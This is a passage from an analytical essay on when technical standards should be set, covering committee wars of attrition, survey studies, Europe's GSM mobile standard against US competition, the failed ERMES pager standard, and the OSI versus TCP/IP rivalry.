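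Both firms would benefit from a better standard, but the firm whose proposal wins gets a larger share. A firm with a good proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer. When the firms are otherwise alike and follow the same strategy, the one with the worse proposal always concedes first. So the committee picks the better design, even though no member could have identified it at the start.

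The drawback is delay, which grows with the firms' vested interest, meaning the gap between what the winner and the loser receive. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the weaker proposal has a quality of 0.5. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the weaker firm holds out for 2.9 years if the winner gets twice as much as the loser, and for 5.8 years if the winner gets three times as much.

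A long enough delay can outweigh the benefit of a better design. With the same range of qualities, choosing the better proposal immediately would yield an average value of 0.67, and an immediate coin toss would yield 0.50. The war of attrition yields 0.53, after allowing for the delay, when the winner gets twice the loser's share. When the winner gets three times as much, it yields only 0.46, less than the immediate coin toss.

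Farrell and Simcoe find that a neutral participant who knows nothing about the proposals' quality can often improve on both methods by letting the firms hold out for a while and then choosing at random. A firm with a weak proposal will usually have conceded by then. If neither firm has, both proposals are probably good, so a wrong choice does little harm and ending the deadlock saves a lot of time. A public authority could do this by setting a deadline for the industry or through a tie-breaking vote.

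Delays this long do occur. Farrell and Simcoe cite the IEC's 1991 annual report, which gave an average development time of 87 months for its standards. By 1999, the IEC claimed to have finished 20% of its standards in less than three years. These figures include time spent on drafting and administration as well as deadlock, so they do not measure the war of attrition alone.

Starting the committee early, while vested interests are still small, would reduce the delay. Licensing rules that limit what the winner can charge for its patents would also reduce it. But the committee can pick the better proposal only if each firm already knows how good its own is. Before anyone has tried the designs, a firm may hold out because it is overconfident. It may also hold out because it can tolerate the delay. Farrell and Simcoe note that small firms are often more eager than large ones to have any standard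 at all, which could favour the large firms' proposals.

### What the surveys can test

These models depend on quantities that are hard to observe, such as the lead at which a market locks in. Surveys of many firms can instead test how standards and uncertainty are related. *Technological Uncertainty and Standardization Strategies* (Riillo, Allamano-Kessler and colleagues, 2022) used a sample of 636 firms from a 2010 innovation survey of Luxembourg companies. The paper counted a firm as facing technological uncertainty if it reported high or medium-high difficulty in predicting technological developments in its main market.

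Among firms facing high uncertainty, 40% worked on standards only outside the formal standards bodies, compared with 27% of other firms. After adjusting for size, industry, research activity and other differences, Riillo and colleagues estimated the gap at 13.3 percentage points. The share of firms that combined this work with membership of a formal body was 1.6 points higher under high uncertainty, but this estimate was not statistically significant (p = 0.116). No firm in the sample worked on standards only through a formal body.

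Riillo and colleagues interpret the larger group as firms that standardize internally and compete to establish their own designs. If they are right, the result fits the idea that firms facing uncertainty try out rival designs before agreeing on one. But the measure is imprecise. The survey asked whether firms took part in technical committees or groups, and the researchers counted a firm as standardizing internally if it said yes but did not belong to a formal body. Some of these firms may have been cooperating in industry consortia.

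The survey also covers a single period, so it cannot show whether uncertainty led firms to work on standards or the other way round. Only about 2% of firms were in the combined group, and Luxembourg has a small economy dominated by services. Above all, the survey measures what firms did under uncertainty, not whether a standard came early or late or how well it turned out. Uncertainty is a poor proxy for timing, because a mature industry can face an unpredictable future and engineers can be confident about a new product.

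Knut Blind, Sören Petersen and Cesare Riillo used German innovation survey data in *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets* (2017) to compare how efficiently firms innovated under formal standards and under government regulation. Where market uncertainty was low, formal standards were associated with lower efficiency and regulation with higher efficiency. Where uncertainty was high, the pattern reversed. One explanation they consider is that regulators know too little about uncertain markets to write good rules, which is close to David's blind giant. The results are a reason for an authority to prefer voluntary standards to binding rules while a market is unsettled, but they are not direct evidence on when those standards should be written.

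The closest evidence on timing comes from Ortt and Egyedi's *Impact of Industry Conditions on Innovation*, which found that pre-existing standards and regulations shortened the adaptation phase of fifty new products. The effect was particularly clear for more radical products and for those that depended more heavily on a larger technological system. Compatibility should matter most for these products, so the result supports the view that waiting for common rules slows adoption.

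However, the existing rules were not written for the new products, and fifty very different products are a small sample for separating the effect of standards from other differences between industries. Because Ortt and Egyedi measured how fast products spread, an inferior design that spread quickly would count in favour of early rules. A more direct test would compare authorities that made different choices about the same technology at about the same time, as Europe and the United States did with digital mobile phones.

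## GSM, a mobile phone standard agreed before the products existed

GSM is the digital mobile phone system that European telephone operators chose in 1987, more than four years before the first commercial network opened. American regulators instead let several digital systems compete. The comparison is imperfect because Europe and the United States differed in other ways that affected how quickly people bought phones.

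### Choosing a radio system before there was a market

In the early 1980s, mobile phones were analogue, and Europe had several incompatible systems, so subscribers often could not use their phones abroad. The Nordic countries shared a system called NMT, and Britain chose another called TACS. In *Operators' cooperation in early GSM standardisation*, Dupuis (2007), who headed the French delegation to the committee that designed GSM, describes most operators of the time as state-owned monopolies that also regulated the industry and protected their national manufacturers.

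The Nordic and Dutch operators proposed this committee in 1982, after an international conference had opened a new radio band around 900 MHz. CEPT, the association of European postal and telephone administrations, agreed and set up the Groupe Spécial Mobile, whose initials gave the system its name. Haug, who chaired the committee for its first ten years, recalls in *The Road To GSM* (2007) that people inside and outside the telephone administrations doubted the project was realistic. CEPT's 26 member countries rarely agreed unanimously, and compliance with its standards was voluntary and often poor. The committee had not yet decided whether the system should be digital.

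France and Germany nearly adopted their own analogue system. Their manufacturers proposed it in 1983, and it would have kept out NMT and TACS. The two countries later chose a European digital system and commissioned four prototype radio designs from Alcatel, LCT, Philips and Bosch. Germany suggested that the GSM committee evaluate the designs, and the committee invited other candidates. According to *Tests in Paris*, part of Ericsson's company history, four Nordic teams applied: the Swedish operator Televerket, Ericsson, Nokia's Mobira and a small Norwegian laboratory called Elab.

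The trials took place near Paris, in the laboratories of the French telecommunications agency, in December 1986 and January 1987. Haug lists six selection criteria: efficient use of spectrum, voice quality, the viability of hand-held phones, the viability of data transmission, the cost of the phone and the cost of the network.

The main dispute was over how to divide the spectrum. In a time-division system (TDMA), phones on the same radio channel take turns transmitting in short time slots. A narrowband design splits the spectrum into many narrow channels that each carry a few calls, while a wideband design uses fewer, wider channels that each carry many.

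Some of the prototypes were barely ready. At the end of October 1986, Televerket's team abandoned its original design, with ten time slots per channel, because it could not get the equalizer to work. The equalizer is the part of a receiver that corrects for echoes of the signal arriving at different times. The team switched to a simpler four-slot design and was still working on the details on the bus to Paris. Its leader, Östen Mäkitalo, later admitted that they could not tell the committee how untested the new design was. Mäkitalo also had a commercial reason to want a narrowband design to win, because the Nordic operators could then reuse their NMT infrastructure.

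Even so, the trials affected the design. In *ERA's proposal*, another part of the same Ericsson history, the engineer in charge of Televerket's tests credits the four-slot prototype with persuading the committee to cut the number of slots from 10–12 to eight. Ericsson also learned that its equalizer worked much better with a different algorithm. A prototype could show what was feasible, but not how a finished network would perform with thousands of users.

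### Madeira and Bonn

The committee met in Madeira from 16 to 20 February 1987. Thirteen countries favoured narrowband, while France and Germany held out for Alcatel's wideband design. The delegates agreed on a digital time-division system and a method of encoding speech, but adopted narrowband only as a working assumption.

Non-technical reasons seem to have kept France and Germany from agreeing with the other countries. Haug writes that their engineers preferred narrowband but their senior officials preferred wideband. Dupuis, from the French side, describes a conflict between two ways of making a standard. Most delegations wanted the committee to write the specifications itself, building on work that many of them had contributed to. Alcatel offered a finished radio technology that performed well, but a significant part of it was proprietary. Adopting it would have given Alcatel a head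 start over other manufacturers.

Ministers from France, Germany, Italy and Britain settled the matter in Bonn on 19 May 1987 by confirming narrowband. They called for operators to commit to building networks, as Britain had requested, and insisted at France's request on slow frequency hopping, in which a phone keeps changing channels during a call. A radio signal can be weak on one frequency and strong on another at the same spot, so a stationary phone that cannot change frequency may lose a call. Hopping also spreads interference more evenly among users.

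The dispute lasted only three months after the Madeira meeting. Nobody had customers or factories for either design in 1987, so the short delay fits Farrell and Simcoe's war-of-attrition model. Ministers could also overrule a national manufacturer, which helped shorten the dispute.

### From an agreement to working networks

On 7 September 1987, operators signed a memorandum of understanding committing them to introduce GSM in 1991. Hillebrand (2007), in *Milestones of the GSM/UMTS Development*, counts 15 operators from 13 countries. That year, the European Community issued a directive requiring its members to reserve part of the 900 MHz band for the system.

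The memorandum was meant to give manufacturers a market. A company would have been reckless to design chips for a network that nobody had promised to build, and an operator that built one alone would have had expensive equipment and nowhere for its customers to roam. A joint promise to build networks addressed both problems. Funk and Methe (2001), in *Market- and committee-based mechanisms in the creation and diffusion of global industry standards*, argue more generally that governments influenced which mobile systems became global standards by affecting each system's actual and expected number of users.

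The committee completed specifications for tendering in 1988, and operators signed ten contracts for network equipment that autumn. Manufacturers then joined the operators in a new body, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), to write the details. Dupuis says it took three years to write the 6,000 pages needed to build the first networks.

ETSI specified GSM in phases and left some features until after launch. The phase 1 specifications, frozen in 1990, covered telephony, text messages, call forwarding, call barring and emergency calls. Phase 2, frozen in 1995, added fax, data and further services, and made later expansion easier. Operators could therefore open networks while engineers were still working on features that few early customers would have used. This phased approach is the mixture of anticipatory and participatory standardization that Sherif saw in GSM.

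GSM systems were running at an exhibition in 1991, but the first commercial service began in January 1992, when Radiolinja opened its network in Finland, according to Tech Insider's *GSM Milestones* (1996). By the end of that year, 13 networks were operating. Hillebrand estimates that GSM had one million users in 1993, 10 million in 1995 and 100 million in 1998.

### The United States lets operators choose

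In the analogue period, the United States had a uniform standard, AMPS, which the FCC approved in the early 1980s, while European countries adopted different systems. For digital service, Europe had the uniform standard and the United States did not. Gandal, Salant and Waverman (2003), in *Standards in wireless telephone networks*, describe how the FCC assigned new spectrum without specifying a technology, and how operators chose among four technologies: GSM, another time-division system, iDEN and code-division multiple access (CDMA). In a CDMA network, many phones transmit on the same wide channel at once, and each call carries its own code so that the receiver can pick it out.

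A phone made for one of these systems did not work on another, but operators interconnected their networks, so a customer with a CDMA phone could call a customer with a GSM phone. VHS and Betamax had no such link. A common standard could still make roaming easier and, through longer production runs, make equipment cheaper. In Choi's model, a network benefit this small would favour experimenting.

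Gandal and colleagues similarly argue that when competing networks are interconnected, compatibility matters to consumers mainly if the networks differ in coverage. By 2003, three of the four American systems had nearly equivalent national coverage, although no regulator had required it.

The United States started later than Europe, which seriously weakens the comparison between them. The FCC did not allocate the new spectrum until 1994 and completed the first auction for it in March 1995. By then, every country in Europe had at least one GSM operator. Some of Europe's lead would have existed even if the FCC had required every American operator to use GSM.

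Americans also paid to receive calls on their mobile phones, as did Canadians and, until 1999, Mexicans. Koski and Kretschmer (2005), in *Entry, Standards and Competition*, found signs that this slowed adoption, but could not separate its effect from those of other characteristics of the three countries. Comparing subscriber numbers alone therefore mixes the effect of the standard with those of late access to spectrum and charges for incoming calls.

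### What happened to adoption, prices and roaming

Cabral and Kretschmer report that adoption was at first faster in Europe than in the United States, at roughly comparable prices, and that roaming was clearly better. By 2007, they write, adoption had reached similar levels and roaming was almost seamless in both markets. The early standard appears to have brought these benefits to Europe some years sooner, though the US market eventually supplied most of them without one.

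Studies of many countries can separate the effect of the standard from the effects of some other differences. In *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation*, Gruber and Verboven (2001) followed 140 countries from 1981 to 1997. They assumed that adoption in each country followed an S-shaped curve, and estimated how the growth rate changed when a country had competing systems, went digital or licensed more than one operator.

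In Gruber and Verboven's more detailed estimates, competing analogue systems slowed growth in subscribers by about 6 to 7 percentage points a year. If this continued for five years early in a market's growth, a country would have about 28% fewer subscribers than with a single system. But the finding is fairly sensitive to the method. When they no longer assumed that countries with different starting levels of adoption would converge, the effect disappeared.

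For digital phones, the estimates also pointed to slower growth under competing systems, but none was statistically significant. Only eight of the 87 countries with digital service had competing systems, and the data ended in 1997. One typical estimate was a slowdown of 9 percentage points a year, with a margin of error from a slowdown of about 38 points to a gain of about 20. Gruber and Verboven say it was too early to draw a reliable conclusion. Their study therefore supports a single standard for analogue phones but provides little evidence about GSM.

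Koski and Kretschmer studied digital service in 25 industrialized countries between 1991 and 2000, looking at when it began, how fast it spread and what it cost. Countries that required a single standard started earlier. They also had faster adoption, but this result was statistically significant only after a correction for the fact that adoption can be observed only in countries that have launched a service.

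The same study found that prices were higher under a single standard. Koski and Kretschmer suggest that operators with incompatible systems compete harder for early customers because those customers will find it expensive to leave. Under a single standard, customers can keep their phones when they change operators, so winning them early is worth less and operators have less reason to cut prices at the start.

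The size of these effects is not credible. Read literally, the price estimate implies that calls were about 280,000 times as expensive under a single standard. The model includes a separate term for each country, which probably makes it hard to isolate the effect of a policy that most countries never changed. At best, the study indicates the direction of the effects.

*Standardization versus Coverage in Wireless Telephone Networks*, an unfinished 2001 draft by Gandal, Salant and Waverman, found instead that countries with several digital standards had, if anything, more subscribers. It compared 25 developed countries from 1994 to 1999, adjusting for price, income, population and other factors, and the estimate was on the border of statistical significance. The draft attributes Europe's early lead to an earlier start. It deserves little weight because it is marked as preliminary and not for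 citation, and the published paper contains no such estimate and leaves the question to future research.

Koski and Kretschmer's results suggest that a common standard may also help countries start earlier. If so, the standard could have contributed to Europe's lead even if that lead came from an earlier start. In the United States, though, the wait for spectrum was long enough to explain a late start by itself.

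Companies with an interest in the outcome helped to pay for some of this research. Nokia, which favoured GSM over CDMA, contributed to Koski and Kretschmer's study. Motorola supported the symposium behind Gandal and colleagues' paper, according to Jamison and Waverman's *Guest Editorial*. This support doesn't show that the results are wrong, but it is a reason not to treat either study as a neutral comparison of the two policies.

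A common standard probably helped digital phones arrive and spread sooner in Europe, but the evidence for this is weaker than GSM's reputation suggests. There is no good evidence that the standard made calls cheaper.

### CDMA and the case for competition

The best argument for the American policy is that it let operators show that CDMA worked. GSM was already well ahead when American operators began to build CDMA networks, yet CDMA succeeded and, according to Gandal and colleagues, offered more and better data services than GSM. Both main third-generation standards, CDMA2000 and Europe's WCDMA, then used CDMA techniques. If the FCC had required GSM, CDMA would have lost its largest potential market, and engineers might have learned much later how well it worked.

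Gruber and Verboven acknowledge this argument, suggesting that competition among digital systems may have slowed adoption in the short run but brought a better technology for the next generation. They could not tell from their data whether the trade-off was worthwhile, because they measured how many people had phones and not the quality of the next generation.

In 2003, the American approach seemed to be winning. CDMA2000 was a fairly simple upgrade for operators that already used CDMA, whereas WCDMA was incompatible with GSM and required largely new equipment. By the end of January, CDMA2000 had almost 32 million subscribers worldwide and WCDMA had 160,000. The European Community had required third-generation service by the end of 2002, but no operator in its member countries had met the deadline with WCDMA. Gandal and colleagues warned that tying operators to WCDMA might prove very costly.

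CDMA2000's early lead was a poor predictor of what followed. Hillebrand's chronology of GSM and its successor records 100 million third-generation users by 2006, when GSM itself had passed two billion. Much of CDMA2000's lead reflected how easily existing CDMA operators could upgrade, so it is stronger evidence about switching costs than about which design was better.

Defenders of GSM can reply that Europe got CDMA anyway, one generation later. Operators eventually replace their networks, and customers replace their phones even sooner, so Europe's early choice was less permanent than the choice of a railway gauge. European users had a common system in the 1990s, and their operators could adopt CDMA techniques once other countries had tried them.

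Although this is a good defence of what Europe did, it only weakly supports early standardization everywhere. Europe could learn from the American experiment only because the United States, a large market, had not followed its example. Choi found this kind of evidence missing after most early agreements. If the United States and Asia had all adopted GSM in 1987, Europe might have had no working CDMA networks to learn from.

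Dupuis replies instead that GSM survived because its designers had been ambitious enough. He argues that CDMA would soon have superseded GSM if the standard had not included frequency hopping. Most delegations had been afraid of frequency hopping's complexity. The compromise let operators decide whether to use it but required every phone to support it, so an operator could turn it on later without replacing its customers' phones.

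The compromise shows how an early standard can leave room for improvement, though it also made every phone more complicated. The claim that it explains GSM's survival, however, is one participant's judgement. Dupuis represented the country that had insisted on hopping, and he does not estimate how GSM would have performed without it.

Europe's choice of WCDMA also shows that a successful early standard can strengthen the firms that write the next one. Gandal and colleagues report that ETSI approved WCDMA in 1999, well before any equipment was available, under rules that weighted votes by European turnover and required 71% for approval. Qualcomm, the main company behind CDMA, had no significant European revenue and objected to a mandatory standard. The European Community eventually allowed other third-generation technologies, but this made almost no practical difference because most European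 operators already supported WCDMA. They may have preferred it because CDMA2000 would have given existing CDMA operators and suppliers an advantage in cost and time. A committee's choice may therefore reflect its members' commercial positions as well as their technical knowledge.

### ERMES, the pager standard that few people used

Europe's method should have worked for pagers too if it was enough to produce a successful standard. Pagers are small devices that receive short messages, and the cheaper ones of the time could not send replies. According to ITWissen's *European radio messaging services (mobile communications) (ERMES)*, CEPT's member countries decided in 1986 to introduce ERMES, a common paging system. It was supposed to let people use one pager anywhere in Europe.

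ERMES had much of the same support as GSM. ETSI published the standard, European authorities reserved common frequencies, and an association formed under a memorandum of understanding promoted it. From 1991, operators building new one-way paging networks had to use it, according to the trade publication RCR Wireless News.

ERMES service was due to begin in 1992, but an analyst quoted in the RCR Wireless News article *ERMES standard likely to remain viable in Europe* said that even limited service did not arrive until late 1995. She said ERMES had no more than 1% or 2% of the European market. An older system called POCSAG had about 90%.

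Pritchard (1997) reported in *Paging crosses the border* that in April 1997 Britain and Germany still had no ERMES coverage because of worries about interference. Infomobile, a French ERMES operator, put the number of subscribers at 665,000, when Europe had about six million pagers. ERMES was technically impressive, with pagers that could receive messages of 9,000 characters and run for about six months on one battery. But an executive at France Telecom's paging division said that an ERMES network cost three times as much to install as a POCSAG network, and that demand for roaming was "a dream of politicians". In his view, laboratories and regulators had designed ERMES with little regard for what operators thought customers wanted.

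Motorola's rival system, FLEX, let operators reuse much of their POCSAG equipment. It was cheaper to build than ERMES, and more manufacturers made pagers for it. It also had a clear path to two-way messaging, which ERMES lacked, although engineers were trying to add a return channel to it. A German operator launched a FLEX network in September 1997, and operators in France, Britain and the Netherlands followed. Eventually the association that promoted ERMES merged into a paging industry group that favoured no particular technology.

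ERMES had some success. RCR Wireless News, in *ERMES charts future*, counted 15 commercial networks in Europe at one point, and some operators in eastern Europe chose it because it was an open standard. Its design does not fully explain its later decline. Falling GSM prices made mobile phones a realistic alternative to pagers, and several paging networks closed as GSM use grew, according to an undated manual from the equipment maker Wavecom. Even a better pager standard might have lost most of its users a few years later.

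ERMES is therefore only one failure, in a market that was about to shrink, so it does not show that early standards usually fail. But it had lost ground to POCSAG and FLEX before paging collapsed, so the rise of GSM does not fully explain its poor start. Operators did not want an expensive system, even one backed by a committee, a reserved band, a memorandum and a legal requirement.

### Which parts of the method mattered

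The evidence is most direct for the trials' influence on the design that the committee chose. They changed the number of time slots and gave the narrowband majority results to cite when France and Germany resisted. Whether the trials also caused GSM's commercial success is much less certain, since nobody built a wideband network to compare it with.

Reserved spectrum is the best-supported condition for an early launch. American operators could not use the new digital bands until the FCC released them, whatever technology they preferred, and ERMES could not cover Britain and Germany while the interference problem remained. GSM also had an unusual advantage in France and Germany. Dupuis points out that manufacturers there had opposed using NMT or TACS as an interim system, which left the 900 MHz band empty and the mobile market largely untapped. GSM therefore had few analogue customers to win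 over in these two large markets, whereas ERMES had to persuade operators to replace POCSAG networks that already worked.

This may also be why the memorandum was more effective for GSM than for ERMES. The GSM contracts followed about a year after the signing, which is consistent with the promise having reassured manufacturers. But operators already had good reasons to build GSM networks, and no study shows how many would have done so without the memorandum. ERMES suggests that a memorandum can help operators coordinate on something they want, but does much less if they doubt that customers will pay for it.

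Experience with analogue networks almost certainly helped the engineers. Nordic operators had already shown with NMT that several countries could share one system. The effect of this experience on the market is less clear. Koski and Kretschmer found that countries with more analogue subscribers introduced digital service earlier in two of their three estimates. Gruber and Verboven found no significant difference in growth between countries that had an analogue system first and those that went straight to digital.

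No study has tested the effect of releasing the specifications in phases. Freezing a basic version in 1990 must have allowed networks to open before the committee had finished fax and data services, but other delays, such as those in developing phones, could have mattered more. The difficulty of adding two-way messages to ERMES is consistent with the idea that an early standard needs a plan for expansion.

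Some of the growth that people credit to GSM probably came from competition between operators, which was not part of the standard. Digital technology could carry three to six times as many calls as analogue technology in the same spectrum, so governments had room to license more firms. In Gruber and Verboven's data, 30 of the 118 countries with analogue service had more than one operator, compared with 48 of the 87 with digital service. In their main estimates, introducing competition between digital operators raised growth by 12 to 18 percentage points a year. This effect was statistically significant throughout, unlike the effect of a single digital standard.

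## OSI and TCP/IP, two routes to a computer network standard

While European telephone operators were agreeing on GSM, engineers in many of the same countries were trying to agree on how computers should exchange data. International committees began to design Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) in the late 1970s, before most of the products that would use it existed. Researchers paid by the US Department of Defense developed TCP/IP on networks they were already using. Governments and large computer companies supported OSI, but by the mid-1990s TCP/IP was the de facto standard. People usually conclude from this that engineers should build first and standardize later, and some now apply that lesson to AI.

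### Two designs for one problem

In *OSI*, a 2013 article in IEEE Spectrum, the historian Andrew Russell traces the rivalry to a dispute about packet switching. A packet-switched network breaks a message into small blocks called packets, which the receiving computer reassembles. The dispute was between datagrams, where each packet travels independently, and virtual circuits, where the network first sets up a connection between the two computers, much like a telephone call. IBM and the telephone monopolies, which wanted to protect their existing revenues, favoured virtual circuits.

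In 1975, an international group of researchers agreed on a datagram protocol, a set of rules for exchanging data. They submitted it to the CCITT, the international committee for telephone and telegraph standards. Telephone engineers dominated the committee and rejected the proposal as too risky and untested. Vint Cerf, who had chaired the group, resigned and joined Bob Kahn at ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, later called DARPA. Many of the others regrouped around a committee that ISO set up in 1977 to design OSI. The CCITT had a reasonable argument for waiting, but its refusal helped create two rival camps.

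OSI's first chairman, Charles Bachman, began with a reference model that divided computer communication into seven layers. Layer 1 covers physical media such as copper cable, layer 4 covers the transport of data between computers, and layer 7 covers applications such as email. Separate committees could then write the protocols for each layer. David and Steinmueller (1996) note in *Standards, trade and competition in the emerging Global information Infrastructure environment* that many people also saw OSI as a commercial strategy to counter IBM's own network architecture.

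TCP/IP has fewer layers than OSI. The Internet Protocol (IP) carries packets across one network after another, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the computers at either end, where it checks that the data has arrived complete and in order. David Clark, an MIT computer scientist, took over technical direction of the project in the early 1980s. In a 1988 conversation published as Pelkey's *Interview of Dave Clark* (2010), he explained that information belongs in IP if a gateway between two networks has to read it, and in TCP if only the end computers need it.

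### The two histories side by side

Most of these dates come from Russell's article:

| Year | OSI | TCP/IP |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | | Cerf and Kahn publish the basic design |
| 1977–78 | ISO forms the committee, and delegates from ten countries hold its first full meeting | MIT researchers contribute ideas from a rival protocol |
| 1980 | | The Defense Department publishes standards for TCP and IP |
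| 1983–84 | ISO publishes the reference model | On 1 January 1983, ARPA stops supporting the ARPANET's old protocol |
| 1985 | The US National Research Council advises the Defense Department to move to OSI | |
| 1988 | The US Commerce Department requires OSI in computers that federal agencies buy after August 1990 | |
| 1992 | | The government-funded internet backbone opens to commercial traffic |
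| 1995 | A revised federal rule lets agencies choose other open standards, including TCP/IP | |
| 1996 | | Internet engineers define IPv6, the successor to the original IP |

Russell's timeline dates the OSI reference model to May 1983, while his text gives 1984. In either case, ISO published it after the ARPANET, the Defense Department's research network, had switched to TCP/IP. The model was only a framework, and many of the protocols that computers would run came later.

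### Early in design, late in use

The first draft of the reference model covered only virtual-circuit connections. According to the online History of Computer Communications, this satisfied the telephone monopolies but left out the main local network technologies, including the method used in Ethernet. The US National Bureau of Standards wanted the government to adopt OSI, but its own network used that method. The committee therefore needed to amend the model and add a datagram protocol.

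Neither side gave way, so the committee made both designs optional. *The Elements of Networking Style* quotes two engineers from BBN, the company that built the ARPANET's packet switches, who recommended in 1979 that an international standard support both, so the compromise was not an obvious mistake. Unlike the firms in Farrell and Simcoe's war of attrition, OSI's delegates could compromise by adding options, which made agreement easier but gave manufacturers' products more ways to differ.

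If a standard leaves five either/or choices to the manufacturer, there are 32 ways to comply. If two products work together only when all five choices match, two manufacturers choosing at random have a 1 in 32 chance of compatibility. Governments tried to solve this problem with profiles, which specified the options suppliers had to use. The American procurement rule was one of these profiles.

The procedure was also slow. Each proposal went through four stages, from working draft to international standard, and any interested party could take part. Hundreds of engineers attended the meetings, and Russell reports that even the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply" drew complaints. John Day, a member of the American delegation, recalled that IBM's representatives skilfully exploited disputes among the others to protect the company's interests.

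When companies first deployed OSI, they often had trouble connecting their products. In *Why Standardization Efforts Fail*, Carl Cargill, who worked on standards at several computer companies, blames this partly on a lack of reference implementations and test suites. A reference implementation is a working program that shows programmers what the standard means, and a test suite checks whether a product follows it. Without them, two companies could read the same standard differently and discover this only when customers tried to connect their products.

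Some components of OSI were based on protocols already in use, although the full set of layers and options was not. *How in the Heck do you lose a layer*, a critique of TCP/IP's architecture, traces one of OSI's transport protocols to the researchers' earlier datagram proposal, which three European networks had adopted in the 1970s.

Meanwhile, TCP/IP was gaining users. DARPA paid programmers to write versions for several operating systems, including Berkeley Unix, from the University of California. A free version for personal computers began when someone complained to Clark that TCP was too complicated for a small computer. He wrote a version of about 1,000 instructions to prove otherwise. His colleagues adapted it for the PC, probably around 1983, and MIT gave it away. Companies could sell it as long as they kept the copyright notice. By contrast, a company that wanted to build OSI products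 had to buy the standards from ISO on paper.

In a 2013 mailing-list reply to Russell's article, Noel Chiappa considers this head start in users a significant cause of OSI's failure, because network effects favoured the larger network. OSI was early by the development clock but late by the adoption clock.

Governments tried to create a market for OSI through their purchases, and some manufacturers made large commitments to it. Digital Equipment Corporation, for example, moved its DECnet architecture to OSI in 1987, according to the Computer History Museum. But an agency could follow a purchasing rule by buying a computer with OSI software and still communicate over TCP/IP. GSM's operators had made a much stronger commitment, because they had promised to build and run networks.

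By 1989, even OSI's supporters were worried. One of them, Brian Carpenter, received a standing ovation for a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" The 1995 revision of the federal rule mostly reflected TCP/IP's existing dominance.

### Clark's argument about timing

Clark is usually credited with "the apocalypse of the two elephants", the argument that a standard must come between two peaks of activity. The first elephant is research, when researchers hold meetings and publish papers on a new subject before their interest declines. The second is investment, when companies discover the subject and spend heavily on products. If a committee writes the standard before the research has settled, it may not understand the subject well enough. If it waits until companies have invested in different designs, those companies may ignore the standard. If the peaks are too close together, the elephants crush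 the committee because investment arrives while it is still working.

Cargill quotes a similar argument from a 1990 note, which recommends standardizing once technical interest is waning but before the parties have too much at stake. He doubts that this ideal situation ever exists for long.

OSI fits the version in which the gap between research and investment is too short. Russell puts American revenue from computer communications at $46 million in 1970 and $4.9 billion in 1988, average growth of about 30% a year. If growth was steady, the industry would have been about six times as large in 1984 as in 1977, when ISO formed the committee. These figures include equipment unrelated to either design, so they only roughly indicate when heavy investment began. But the committee started while networking research was active and was still producing protocols when companies were investing heavily.

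TCP/IP fits Clark's argument less well. The Defense Department published the TCP/IP standards in 1980, when researchers were still learning how to connect networks, so they should have been poor. TCP/IP's addresses did turn out to be too short, but it still won. The argument also leaves a lot of room to choose when a standard was "written". For OSI, one could choose the first meeting, the reference model or the first complete set of protocols, and reach a different verdict each time.

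The right moment to set a standard is also hard to recognize as it happens. In March 1988, Clark told Pelkey that ISO's standards might or might not eventually displace TCP/IP. The Commerce Department chose OSI that year. Clark called OSI "the standards elephant of yesterday" in *A Cloudy Crystal Ball*, a talk he gave to internet engineers in July 1992.

The argument is more useful as advice about speed. OSI's committee took about six years to produce a framework, and the protocols took longer, so OSI needed a long gap between research and investment. A faster committee would have had a better chance of finishing before the gap closed, even if nobody could say exactly when that would happen.

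### Requiring programs that work together

In the same talk, Clark summarized the approach of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as "rough consensus and running code". *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war*, Russell's 2006 study, treats the phrase as expressing the engineers' political as well as technical values. The IETF's procedure also changed what a committee could know before giving a standard final approval.

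Under rules the IETF published in 1996, a specification could advance through three levels: Proposed Standard, Draft Standard and Internet Standard. To become a Draft Standard, it needed successful experience in use and at least two independent implementations that worked together and came from different code bases. Any optional feature that had not been demonstrated in two such implementations had to be removed before the specification could advance.

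Independence matters because separate teams can interpret the same text differently. Suppose a specification requires a message to begin with its length but does not state whether the length includes the opening label. One team counts the label and another leaves it out. Each team's program works with other copies of itself, so neither team notices a problem until the two programs fail to communicate. The failure exposes the ambiguity while the committee can still correct the text.

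The IETF's rule also made options harder to add. An OSI delegate could win an argument by adding an option to the text, but an option in an IETF specification needed two teams willing to build it. By the time a specification reached the second level, the committee knew that people could implement it from the text and that at least two teams had implemented each remaining feature.

Some faults appear only in regular use. Clark recalled that email was the first major application on the network to run without someone watching it. If a remote login failed, the user could log in again, but a mail program had to recover by itself. Keeping one running reliably took far more work than programmers had expected, perhaps ten times as much by Clark's loose estimate. A short test between two programs might not have revealed this, so the separate requirement for experience in use was important.

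The IETF's written rule had less influence than the slogan suggests. It did not apply to Proposed Standards, and companies often built products from those. Many specifications never advanced further, and in 2011 the IETF merged the top two levels. A design could therefore become a de facto standard before anyone formally applied the rule. The IETF dates from 1986, three years after the ARPANET switched to TCP/IP, so the rule cannot explain TCP/IP's early lead. At most, it formalized the researchers' existing practice.

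Working programs alone were also not enough. Many engineers saw Xerox's rival protocol family, XNS, as TCP without the needless complexity. For a time, manufacturers on the American west coast split almost evenly between XNS and TCP/IP. But Xerox never published its protocols for remote login and email and kept its printing protocol a trade secret, so other companies could not build a complete, compatible system. Clark thought this hurt XNS as much as the free distribution of TCP/IP did.

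### What the simple moral leaves out

TCP/IP won partly because the U.S. government required some users to adopt it. The Defense Department made it the standard for military networking, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol Wars*, and ARPA forced its contractors to adopt it by withdrawing support for the old ARPANET protocol. Clark said that the researchers had to "legislate" the change, which they had planned about three years ahead. Most users accepted the reasons for switching but would have preferred to do it in another year.

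Both OSI and TCP/IP had government mandates, but ARPA's mandate for TCP/IP was easier to enforce. ARPA controlled the network and paid the people who used it, so it could shut off the older protocol. It had also paid for working versions of TCP/IP before the deadline to switch. The Commerce Department could do little more than tell agencies to buy OSI products, which were less ready.

ARPA also had fewer people to satisfy. The internet's designers had only one customer, the Defense Department, according to a summary of Russell's book on open standards quoted in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026). OSI's committee had to reconcile computer companies, telephone monopolies and national governments. In his 2013 article, Russell identifies OSI's openness to all these parties as its fatal flaw. If he is right, starting OSI five years later would not have saved it, because the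 same parties would still have disagreed and would have had more invested in their own designs.

After Russell published his 2006 article, OSI veterans contacted him, and Day told him that it had missed much of the story. Their response gave him reason to be careful about accounts written from the winning side. He then interviewed participants in the United States and France for his later account.

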